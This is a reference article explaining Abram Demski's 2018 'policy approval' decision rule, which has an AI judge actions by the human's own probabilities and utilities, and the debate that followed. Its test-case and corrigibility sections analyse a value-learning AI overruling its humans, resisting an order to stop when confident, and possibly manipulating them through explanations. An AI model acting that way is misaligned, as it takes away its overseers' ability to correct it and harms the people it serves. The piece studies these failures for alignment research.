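# Abram Demski's "Policy Approval": judging an AI's actions by the beliefs of the humans it serves

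## Why a person's values are hard to separate from their beliefs

Abram Demski proposed policy approval in 2018, while he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, as a decision rule for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. The AI takes the action with the highest expected value according to the person's beliefs and values, instead of learning only the person's values and pursuing them using its own beliefs.

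To learn only a person's values, an observer must tell them apart from everything else that shapes the person's behavior. Human error makes this difficult, and an ambiguity between belief and value remains even for a person who never errs.

### Expected utility and value learning

Decision theorists describe a rational agent with two sets of numbers. A probability function P gives the agent's degree of belief in each possible world, and a utility function U gives how good each world would be for that agent. The expected utility of an action A is an average over the worlds it might lead to, in which likelier worlds count for more:

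EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) × U(s), with the sum running over all worlds s.

A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utilities measure preference, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Bangkok's position relative to the other two is fixed, but only because the lottery's chances are given.

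Value learning reverses this reasoning. An AI observes what a person does, infers a utility function that would explain it, and then maximizes that function, normally under its own probabilities. Demski's example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function (roughly, a utility function evaluated at each step). A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning therefore learns to get that person coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

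In one of their examples, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. The human makes two items first. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. After seeing two staples, the robot can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an expected value of 1/6. Its best move is to make 90 staples, which have an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

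This inference works because the robot knows exactly how the human's choice depends on θ. The human and the robot also share the same model of the world and the same prior (the probabilities they hold before any evidence), so θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot does not. A real assistant would have neither advantage, because the people it serves make mistakes and hold beliefs that differ from its own.

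### Any behavior fits any values

A learner that treats every action as a sign of preference will conclude that someone who forgets an appointment wanted to miss it. To avoid this, it must estimate what the person wants and how well their choices serve those wants at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot determine either one. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been studying this problem when he challenged Demski to write up the examples behind policy approval.

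Their proof assumes the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so the problem is not a lack of data. They then split the policy into a reward function R and a "planner" p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) equals the observed policy. Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that returns the observed policy no matter what reward function it is given.

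The same behavior can therefore fit several quite different people. One has recognizable values and ordinary biases. Another is perfectly rational and values each action because it is the action they take. A third values nothing and acts by rote. A fourth has the opposite of the first person's values and a planner that gets everything backward. Further observation cannot tell them apart, since all four would do the same things in all circumstances.

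Armstrong gave a smaller illustration in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. A simple agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. The switch might be coercive brain surgery that overrides the agent's real preference, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. All three readings fit the agent's algorithm, even though it is fully known.

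When many hypotheses fit the data, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given any planner and reward that fit the person's behavior, a short program can compute the person's policy, and another can turn that policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as the one in which the person acts by rote. The absurd pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation. A short program can also reverse the sign of both planner and reward, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

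They also argued that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. These gaps do little to help the learner, because the sign reversal adds very little length in any ordinary language, and that is enough to defeat a preference for simplicity.

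Yet people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that humans must share beliefs, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They called these beliefs normative assumptions. Armstrong hoped to give an AI enough of them and let data supply the rest, but which assumptions would be enough remained an open question.

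### Beliefs and values mix even without mistakes

A poker example in an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann suggests a different difficulty. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is improbable given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and, going by the cards, thinks she is ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and judges from his manner that she is behind. Her aims in this hand are exact opposites on the two readings, but so are her beliefs about who is ahead, so calling is rational either way.

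More evidence would help separate Alice's values from her beliefs. An observer could watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, or could inspect her decision procedure, if it was clear what its parts represented. But for some agents, no choice, real or hypothetical, would distinguish their values from their beliefs.

This follows from the decision theory in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions, including ones about its own acts, and each proposition has a probability and a desirability, or utility. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when a set of preferences can be represented this way. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) also restates a theorem on how far the preferences determine these numbers. They don't determine them uniquely, because an agent's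 probabilities and utilities can change together without changing any preference. Demski calls such a change a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, and researchers at MIRI informally use the word "probutility" for probability and utility taken as one object.

The simplest version starts with a utility scale on which the average utility over all worlds, by the agent's own probabilities, is zero. It multiplies the probability of each world by 1 + cU, where c is a constant and U is the utility of that world, and divides the utility by the same factor. The new probabilities still sum to one, and the product of probability and utility in each world stays the same. An action that had expected utility V now has expected utility V / (1 + cV), which rises whenever V rises, so the ranking of actions cannot change.

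The rotation works only if the factor 1 + cU is positive in every world, because probabilities cannot be negative. If the agent's utilities are unbounded in both directions, only c = 0 meets this condition, so the probabilities are unique. If they are bounded above and below, many values of c meet it, and the probabilities can vary considerably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can fit the same preferences but disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

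Demski illustrated the idea with an agent that cares only about worlds where love is real. This agent may appear to ignore evidence that love is an illusion. One can describe it as indifferent to what happens if love is not real, or as nearly certain from the start that love is real. Both descriptions predict the same choices.

In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, by contrast, preferences do yield a single probability function. To get it, Savage had the agent rank a very large set of acts, including impossible ones, such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. He also assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* proves that this assumption cannot be tested using preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms, and that without it infinitely many priors fit those preferences. Savage's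 unique probabilities are therefore partly a matter of convention. The philosopher James Joyce favors a more direct remedy, which is to add the person's own judgments about which events are more likely than others, but then the probabilities no longer come from preferences alone.

### A worked example

This example uses numbers made up for this reference. A person can take action A or action B. Each action leads to one of two worlds, and each of the four worlds has probability 1/4. The average utility is zero, and c is 0.1.

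| World | Probability | Utility | Factor (1 + 0.1U) | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 0.25 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 4.44 |
| A, worse | 0.25 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −2.5 |
| B, better | 0.25 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.225 | −1.11 |
| B, worse | 0.25 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −10 |

The first description gives A a value of 3 and B a value of −3. The second gives A a value of (0.45 × 4.44 − 0.20 × 2.5) / 0.65, or 2.31, and B a value of −4.29. The person chooses A under both. The second describes a more hopeful person, who thinks either action will probably lead to the better world, but who dreads the worst world twice as much. If c were −0.1, the best world would be the least likely of the four, at 0.05, and the person would still choose A.

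Now suppose an AI has learned this person's utilities and combines them with its own beliefs. The AI is certain that A would lead to its worse world, and it believes B has a 0.8 probability of leading to its better one. If it learned the first set of utilities, A is worth −2 and B is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.8, so the AI picks B. If it learned the second set, A is worth −2.5 and B is worth −2.89, so it picks A.

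The AI has made no error in either case, since both sets of utilities come from a correct description of the person's preferences and the AI's beliefs are the same. The rotation preserved the person's ranking only because the probabilities changed along with the utilities, and the AI has discarded those probabilities. If the AI's own probabilities had been multiplied by the same factors, B would have ranked higher under both descriptions (−2.20 against −2.5 under the second). But the AI formed its beliefs from its own evidence, and the person's choices give no reason to treat one description as the original and convert the other to it.

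The problem arises only when a choice involves risk. Both descriptions rank the four worlds in the same order, so an AI that was certain of every outcome would make the same choice under either. When the AI has to weigh chances, maximizing "human utility under AI beliefs" can lead to different actions depending on which description it uses, and the person's preferences alone don't determine which one to use. Demski's rule avoids this problem by using the person's probabilities and utilities together, so any rotation cancels out.

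### Choosing from a fixed prior

Demski modeled policy approval on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary agent revises its probabilities as evidence arrives and then does whatever looks best, and it can sometimes foresee that its later self will act in a way it now dislikes. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor of behavior tosses a coin. On heads it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $10 on tails. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $495 on average. After tails, the agent gains nothing by paying, so one that reasons from its updated beliefs refuses, which means it would have received nothing on heads. An updateless agent instead uses its starting probabilities, or prior, to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet, and keeps to that policy whatever it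 later observes. The outcome then depends heavily on the prior, and in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Demski described the choice of prior as a basic problem for UDT. A person and an AI can be related much like an earlier and a later self, since the person may foresee disliking what the AI will do because its beliefs differ. Policy approval has the AI choose using the person's prior.

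## The 2018 proposal and its three test cases

Demski set out his rule in a short post on LessWrong, an online forum for writing on rationality and AI. The post, now titled *Policy Alignment* (2018), is dated June 30 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum. It came out of two conversations. In one, Demski claimed that an agent which learns a person's utility function and tries to maximize it is still not perfectly aligned with that person, which prompted Armstrong's challenge. The alternative to value learning emerged from the other conversation, with Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

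### The rule

Demski started with a perfectly rational person, which sets aside the errors that make real human values so hard to infer. This person has a probability function P_H and a utility function U_H. A robot is trying to help and must choose among several actions, a_1 to a_n. What the person would like it to do is:

R(e) = argmax over a_i of Σ P_H(s | R(e) = a_i) × U_H(s), with the sum running over all worlds s.

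Here e is the robot's epistemic state, meaning everything it knows and has observed, and R(e) is the action it takes in that state. "Argmax" picks the action that makes the sum largest. P_H(s | R(e) = a_i) is the probability the person assigns to world s given that the robot takes action a_i in state e, and U_H(s) is how good that world is for the person. Demski also allowed a causal version of this probability, for people who judge an act only by its effects and ignore what it would be evidence for.

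The condition R(e) = a_i means that the robot would take action a_i if it were in state e, whether or not it ever is in that state. The rule is updateless because the sum still includes worlds in which e never occurs. Those worlds can affect the choice if something in them depends on what the robot would have done in e.

Usually nothing in those other worlds does depend on it, so they add the same amount to every action, and only the worlds where e occurs affect which action is best. Suppose a household robot hears a leak alarm. Its owner believes that a leak has a 1% chance of occurring, that the alarm sounds for 90% of leaks, and that it sounds 5% of the time when there is no leak. The owner loses 10 units of utility if the water is shut off and 500 if a real leak is ignored. Without the alarm, the owner would leave the water on, at an average loss of 5. But the robot compares two ways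 of responding to an alarm. Shutting off the water whenever the alarm sounds loses 10 × 0.0585, or about 0.6 on average, while ignoring the alarm loses 500 × 0.009, or 4.5. The robot shuts off the water, just as the owner would after hearing the alarm. So the robot uses its own evidence but interprets it according to the owner's beliefs.

The robot cannot calculate any of this directly because it has no direct access to the person's probabilities and utilities. Demski used his new term, "policy approval", for any attempt to approximate the rule, and he left out his speculations about how to build such an agent. The rule defines what the AI should aim for, but an engineer would still need a method for achieving it.

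The value learner in his examples follows the same formula with one change, which is that the AI's own prior, P_R, takes the place of P_H:

R(e) = argmax over a_i of Σ P_R(s | R(e) = a_i) × U_H(s).

In Demski's setup, this agent knows U_H exactly from the start, so errors in learning the person's values cannot explain its failures. It is also updateless, which rules out the objection that an ordinary updating agent was bound to fail the standard puzzles. The two agents differ only in whose probabilities they use.

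That difference also determines how much each agent has to learn. The policy-approval agent has to learn only the person's probutilities, because P_H and U_H enter the sum together. The value learner must also pick one of the probability-utility pairs that are equivalent under Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

Critch (2017) had already reached a related conclusion about machines that serve more than one person, though Demski's post does not cite it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, he considered two players with different beliefs who build a machine together. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Critch proved that such a policy must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs.

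To see why, suppose both players want the same prize, and one thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 while the other thinks it is 0.1. If the machine gives the prize to the first player if it rains and to the second if it doesn't, each expects to win with probability 0.9. A machine that relied on its own estimate of 0.5 would rate this no better than tossing a coin, although both players prefer it. Under the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, the machine should maximize a fixed weighted sum of the players' utilities, but Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that the theorem fails when the players have different priors. With only one player, Critch's condition reduces to Demski's rule that no other machine would be better to build by that person's own expectations.

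### A digit of pi

Demski's first test case is a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. A predictor called Omega looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the AI for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid in the even case. Demski specified no stakes, so these are the usual ones, as in LessWrong's entry on the problem. The AI starts with a database of theorems that includes the first million digits of pi, and these count as part of its prior. The person it serves knows at most a hundred digits.

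Suppose the digit is even, and Omega asks for the money. The person considers odd and even equally likely, so by their beliefs a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. The value learner is certain the digit is even, so it calculates that paying is worth −$100 and refuses. The person wishes it had agreed. If Omega approaches the person instead, the value learner may try to stop them from paying, as far as it can without going against their other values.

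Policy approval pays because of the exact form of its rule. The AI's state e includes its knowledge that the digit is even. If the rule conditioned the person's beliefs on the AI being in state e, those beliefs would become certain that the digit is even, and paying would again be worth −$100. The rule conditions only on what the AI would do in that state, so the $10,000 stays in the calculation. The value learner is also updateless, but this doesn't help it because its prior already included the digit.

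Decision theorists already knew a version of this conflict that involves no humans. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that cannot compute the digit but has to write a successor that can. Its only choice is whether the successor should pay, which is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI will therefore write a successor that pays. But when Omega asks, the successor may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a capable agent that refuses is in some sense inconsistent, because a less capable agent would have designed it to pay. A person who hands decisions to an AI that knows more mathematics is in much the same position as the less capable agent.

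The case is persuasive only to someone who thinks that paying is right, and people disagree about that even when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. According to LessWrong's entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. Paying seems much less attractive when the request is a single surprise.

### A prior that is too broad

One response is that nobody should put facts into an AI's prior that its user does not know. Demski's second case therefore goes to the opposite extreme, a prior with no information about our world in particular. His example is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, uses a prior of this kind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reproduces the formula,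 which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a world whose program is 10 bits shorter than another's counts 1,024 times as much.

AIXI narrows this range as it learns, because it discards environments that do not match its observations. An updateless agent keeps all of them in its calculations, so Earth may carry little weight in its decisions even after it has clearly found itself there.

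This allows strange bargains. Demski imagined a world that is more probable than ours under the AI's prior and is home to many Omegas. They ask the AI to pursue alien values in most universes, including ours, and in return they will maximize U_H in their own world. If their world has 1,024 times the weight of ours, the AI should accept a loss of 100 units of human utility on Earth in exchange for a gain of one unit there. But if the humans consider that world a million times less probable than their own, they would value the same gain at a millionth of a unit on Earth and refuse. An AI following policy approval would accept the bargain only if the humans would favor it, so in this case it would refuse too.

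Demski did not think this particular scenario was very probable, but he found it plausible that some strange universes have more weight than ours in the Solomonoff prior and that some of them might offer such deals. Nobody can check this by calculating the weights, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. The case is therefore better evidence that the choice of prior matters than that this failure would happen.

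The two cases limit what a designer can achieve by adjusting the AI's prior. An AI whose prior contains too much knowledge turns down deals that the person wants, while one whose prior contains too little accepts deals that the person would reject. Demski concluded that an updateless AI should use the human's prior, which he called essentially the main point of his post. Adjusting the AI's prior until both problems disappeared would also move it toward the human's prior.

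### A disagreement with no time to settle it

In the third case, which involves no predictor or other universes, the AI and the humans have different priors on some specific issue. The same evidence therefore leads the AI to think a plan will probably do a lot of good and the humans to think it will probably do a lot of harm. The AI has to decide before anyone can test who is right.

Suppose the humans' utility is 100 for success, −1,000 for failure, and 0 for doing nothing. The AI puts the chance of success at 0.95, while the humans put it at 0.10 even after allowing for the AI's evidence.

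| Whose beliefs | Chance of success | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 0.95 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = +45 |
| The humans' | 0.10 | 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 1,000 = −890 |

The value learner carries out the plan, and the policy-approval agent does not. Given these stakes, the plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Both agents apply that threshold because they have the same utilities, but they differ in whose estimate of the chance of success has to exceed it.

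Demski conceded that one might doubt such a standoff would ever happen. The humans probably want to be involved in big decisions about their future, and because that wish is part of their utility function, a value learner would have a reason to set up safeguards in advance. How much protection this gives depends on how strong the wish is. If being overruled lowers the humans' utility by 60 units, the plan is worth −15 to the value learner, so it does not act. If the AI's confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the plan is worth 89 before that loss is subtracted and 29 after, so the value learner acts. Under policy approval, the AI's greater confidence makes no difference unless it also changes what the humans would believe.

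Demski thought that policy approval, unlike value learning, does the right thing here. The humans could still be wrong about the plan. If 0.95 is an accurate estimate, they lose 45 units on average because the AI holds back. The case shows, without relying on exotic decision theory, that an AI can know people's values perfectly and still do something they strongly oppose. That makes it the most relevant of the three to a real assistant.

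### Two speculative advantages

Demski suggested two further benefits of policy approval and described both as very speculative. One concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what an agent knows, such as an uncomputed digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical updatelessness" among the open problems of decision theory because UDT assumes an agent with ordinary probabilities, and this assumption does not fit logical uncertainty well. An updateless agent has to choose how much mathematics to include in its fixed prior. If it leaves out too much, it runs into the difficulties of the second test case. Demski hoped policy approval might make this choice unnecessary, since the AI would take the human's perspective, including the human's ignorance of mathematics.

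This might only move the difficulty from the AI to the human. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out that no consistent set of probabilities can treat the axioms of arithmetic as certain and also give the millionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being odd, because the axioms determine the digit. A person who gives even odds in the first test case therefore does not have a probability function in the strict sense, which the rule as written requires.

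The other possible benefit concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its human overseers correct or stop it. Armstrong was somewhat pessimistic about achieving this. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes that would interfere with that goal. A value learner can resist whenever it is confident enough that its plan is good and that the humans are opposing it irrationally. In the third test case, a value learner ordered to stop would still calculate that continuing is worth +45.

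An AI that follows policy approval can believe that its plan is good and still obey an order to stop, because it recognizes that the humans would want it to obey regardless of what it thinks of the plan. Demski noted that this is not guaranteed, since the AI might conclude that the humans would not want it to defer in some particular case. He suggested building in a strong bias against that conclusion, so that the AI would need a lot of evidence to reach it, but he did not work out how to do this.

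### Approval-directed agents and the change of name

Demski first called his proposal "policy approval", and he worried from the start that people would confuse it with an earlier idea from Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents Christiano's procedure using a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not actually have to rate anything. Arthur could, for instance, predict how Hugh would score an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think.

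Both proposals make human judgment the standard for the AI's actions, but Christiano's judge is an improved version of Hugh, while Demski's is the person with their current beliefs and values. The improved Hugh may have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight, and his abilities can grow over time. The difference matters when the judge knows more than the AI. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh would rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes a risk that Hugh might never have accepted. Christiano suggests that Hugh could penalize risky behavior or give ratings that reflect how bad each outcome would be. Demski's rule has no separate rating scale to get wrong, because its sum already includes the utilities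 of the outcomes.

The two proposals also differ in what they judge. Hugh rates a single action in the situation Arthur actually faces, while Demski's rule evaluates a policy, one situation at a time, from the standpoint of the person's prior. In the pi case, a Hugh who understood the situation would know that the digit is even and might well rate refusal higher. He could also rate payment higher on principle, since Christiano's procedure leaves that to him. Demski's rule commits the AI to a decision theory and a prior. Christiano counted his procedure's flexibility as an advantage because designers would not have to lock in either one, when it might turn out to be bad.

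Finally, Demski's rule describes the human with a probability function and a utility function, which assumes that their preferences are coherent. Christiano's proposal requires only a prediction of the ratings Hugh would give, and these might not fit any utility function. If Hugh were perfectly rational, rated each action by its expected utility, and learned nothing from further thought, the two proposals would recommend the same action, except in puzzles such as counterfactual mugging.

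Demski saw similarities between the two ideas but did not think they justified using the word "approval" for both, and asked readers for a better name. Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, suggested "policy alignment", by analogy with "value alignment". Demski agreed that this was an improvement, partly because "policy approval" sounds like something a government does, and edited the post to match. Shah (2018), a summary of the post published in *Alignment Newsletter #13* two days after it appeared, uses the original name.

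## The objections of 2018 and Demski's replies

In a short opinion attached to that summary, Shah disagreed with the post but thought he had most likely misunderstood it. Several commenters also objected to its conclusion, and Demski had already listed some objections of his own in the post. The debate was brief and informal, and Demski left some of the harder points unanswered.

### Human beliefs are often wrong

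An AI that relies on human beliefs would seem to be limited by human ignorance. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* imagined an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers, perhaps through a very complex simulation, but can't explain this to its owner. The commenter thought the AI should buy the ticket, even though the owner, unaware of what it knows, would prefer that it didn't.

Demski replied that this depends on how reliable the owner thinks the AI is. If the owner believes the AI is usually right when it is confident about lottery numbers, they will approve of the policy of buying a ticket in such cases, and the AI will buy one even if the owner doesn't know the numbers. The owner has no reason to want the ticket if they believe the AI's confidence about lotteries means nothing.

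How much trust the owner needs depends on the stakes. The numbers here are made up for this reference, and money stands in for utility. A ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1,000,000. If the owner thinks the AI's numbers will win with probability p, buying is worth p × 1,000,000 − 2, which is positive whenever p is above 2 in a million. Even an owner who thinks the AI is nearly always wrong would want the ticket. The plan in the third test case, with 100 units to gain and 1,000 to lose, needs a p above about 91%. The lottery is a weak objection because the owner needs so little trust in the AI to agree.

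As that case showed, the rule leads to worse outcomes when people distrust an AI that deserves their trust, but the same caution protects them from an overconfident AI. If the AI is 99% sure of such plans but only 80% of them succeed, an owner who doubts them avoids an average loss of 120 units. Demski accepted that the AI should hold back either way. He thought an AI would not be very corrigible if it bought the ticket no matter how deluded people believed it to be. He also thought it made no sense for people to build an AI to act in ways they have good reason to consider unreliable.

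Demski also argued that an AI that starts from a person's prior still learns from evidence, as the robot with the leak alarm did. If the person trusts certain machine learning algorithms more than their own judgment, the AI can run those algorithms and use the results. These replies counter the objection that policy approval wastes what the AI knows. They also mean that the person's judgment about which sources to trust limits what the AI can do.

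### A better prior might be enough

The commenter with the lottery example also thought Demski's test cases showed only that maximizing a utility function is hard, even for an AI that knows the right one. On this view, if a value learner accepts strange bargains because its prior is too broad, it is just bad at maximizing human utility.

Demski agreed in part. No agent can foresee all the consequences of an action, so it has to maximize expected utility as a proxy for utility, and bad beliefs can make it a bad proxy. But he did not think a perfect prior would be enough. If an AI had a prior that matched the universe exactly, people would still have no reason to trust the AI, and they might reasonably decide it was overconfident and try to shut it down. It would be aligned in his sense only if it could explain, in terms they understood, why its prior had to be right.

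The commenter would have been happy with such an AI even if it could not explain itself, but doubted that anyone could build one. By this point the two disagreed mainly about what "aligned" should mean. The commenter thought it was enough for an AI's actions to really serve people's values, while Demski also wanted people to have good grounds for trusting it. His examples cannot show which definition is right, but his is more useful to people who have to decide whether to switch an AI on.

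A person who knew the digit of pi was even would not pay Omega, so the commenter was also puzzled that someone who doesn't know the digit, but knows that the AI does, would want the AI to let them pay. The two attitudes are consistent because learning that the AI knows the digit leaves the person's own odds at 50-50, and Omega's prediction takes the AI's interference into account. If the AI would step in whenever the digit is even, Omega never pays the $10,000, and the person loses a policy they value at $4,950.

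Demski recognized that this case would not persuade anyone who rejects paying in the first place, so he offered another. Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the AI can take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 only if it predicts that the AI will take half. Omega's algorithm is simple and quick, but it uses a stronger logic that lets it predict an AI with more computing power than it has. A short proof of what Omega does is already in the AI's mathematical database, and so in its prior. The value learner therefore knows how much is in the box and has no reason to take only half, so it takes everything and gets $10.

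An AI following policy approval makes the choice that the person would expect to pay more. If the person thinks Omega predicts correctly with probability q, taking half is worth 500q + 5(1 − q) and taking everything is worth 10q + 1,000(1 − q). Half is better if q is above about 0.67. Demski wrote that the AI would quite possibly take "all the money" here, and the commenter asked whether he meant half. Demski did not answer, but his argument requires half, since otherwise both agents would end up with $10. A person who considers only what pressing the button causes would want to take everything, because Omega has already filled the box.

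The commenter replied that the example is self-defeating. What Omega does depends on what the AI will do, so a proof about Omega also settles the AI's action and leaves the AI nothing to decide. Without that proof in its prior, a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500. Demski answered that the AI might not recognize the proof as one about itself, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI could then know the prediction while still unsure of its own choice, and its probabilities could no longer connect the two. He agreed that this loss of influence was the problem.

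Removing the proof helps only if the AI still knows enough to understand the situation and work out what its policies would lead to. Demski called this the problem of constructing a "thin" prior. As in his first two test cases, he thought the human's prior was the right place to stop removing knowledge.

This answer works for the box only because the person doesn't know the proof. If they had read it but missed its connection to the AI's choice, their prior would lead the AI to take everything and get $10. The exchange supports Demski's claim that a value learner's success depends on its prior, but it gives less reason to think that a human prior always contains the right amount of knowledge.

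### Evidence changes beliefs but not values

Demski also cited Jeffrey-Bolker rotation as a reason to doubt that a "true human utility function" exists apart from a person's beliefs. The commenter felt that there must still be a real difference between probability and utility, perhaps that new information changes probabilities but not an idealized utility function.

Demski's next reply did not address this suggestion, but the mathematics of rotation implies that watching a person learn does not reveal which description of them is correct. Under both descriptions, the person updates on evidence in the ordinary way and the utility of each world stays fixed. The two descriptions also continue to predict the same choices. In the earlier worked example, a person prefers action A to action B under both descriptions. Suppose they learn that A would lead to its worse world and B to its better one.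 A is now worth −2 and B −1 under the original description, and A is worth −2.5 and B −1.11 under the rotated one, so both descriptions predict that the person switches to B.

The objection is stronger outside this idealized setting. Another commenter pointed to information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory of agents with limited ability to process information, in which behavior also depends on a mixture of prior and utility. The commenter thought one could sometimes separate the two by observing how a person updates. People can also report their beliefs, which is a different kind of evidence from their choices. Rotation shows that one cannot separate belief from value using preferences alone, but other evidence might still separate them.

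### Doing better than the human

In what he called a strawman reading, Shah took Demski to be recommending imitation learning, in which an AI copies what a person does, over inverse reinforcement learning, a form of value learning. The two differ when the AI and the person know different things, and Shah thought imitation was the wrong choice. The commenter in the lottery exchange made the same comparison in nearly the same words, and asked how an AI following Demski's rule could ever do better than a human. The usual answer is that the AI predicts the future more accurately, but an AI following the rule seems to lose that advantage.

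Demski considered the comparison fairly good but imperfect. The rule has the AI search for actions that score well by the person's beliefs and values, and the person may never have thought of those actions or had the computing power to find them. When a reader asked for an example, he described an AI with a subroutine for solving complex planning problems. Its user can formally state everyday management problems from work, trusts the subroutine, and wants to know the answers, so the AI provides them. More generally, if the person trusts an algorithm's beliefs more than their own, the AI can maximize the person's utility under those beliefs, because the person would prefer that. The trust can also be conditional, as long as the AI can check the conditions.

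A commenter also compared Demski's rule with iterated distillation and amplification, a training method that Christiano proposed. In this method, a person tackles hard problems with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. Engineers train a faster assistant to imitate the whole team, and the person then works with copies of the new one. Repeating this could produce a system that is very good at chess or Go, even though human judgment guides its training throughout. Demski agreed that the two ideas had interesting connections and hoped to write about them. The comparison makes it plausible that human approval does not limit an AI to human ability, but it does not show that Demski's rule would produce the same gains.

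One commenter doubted that the AI would be allowed to give a useful answer, because it judges its actions by the person's present beliefs, and the person would think any specific string of text unlikely to be the right answer. Designers could avoid this by making "tell me the right answer" a basic action. But then they might as well make "do the right thing" a basic action too, and the AI would again be optimizing utility without being constrained by human beliefs. Demski promised to try to write up a proof that the AI could do what he had described.

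The form of his rule already answers part of this objection. Suppose the AI's planner produces a six-digit code for a locked safe. Before the planner runs, the person gives any particular code a one-in-a-million chance of being right. But the rule concerns what the AI should do once the planner has produced this code. If the person thinks the planner is right 99% of the time, they would want the AI to tell them the code it finds.

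This works less well when the AI's advantage is pure calculation. A real person would learn a lot from a faster calculator, but the perfectly rational person in Demski's rule would learn nothing. The difficulty is the same as with the digit of pi, because the rule as written does not allow for ignorance of mathematics.

The AI might instead explain its plan to win the person's approval. The lottery commenter warned that if the explanation changes the person's probabilities and utilities, the AI is aligned to something it can manipulate. Demski did not answer this directly. Under his rule as he wrote it, the AI uses the beliefs the person started with, so persuading the person does not raise a plan's score. The AI would explain the plan only if the person already expected such explanations to lead to better decisions. An AI that measured approval after the explanation would have a reason to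 manipulate, so the danger depends on how engineers approximate the rule.

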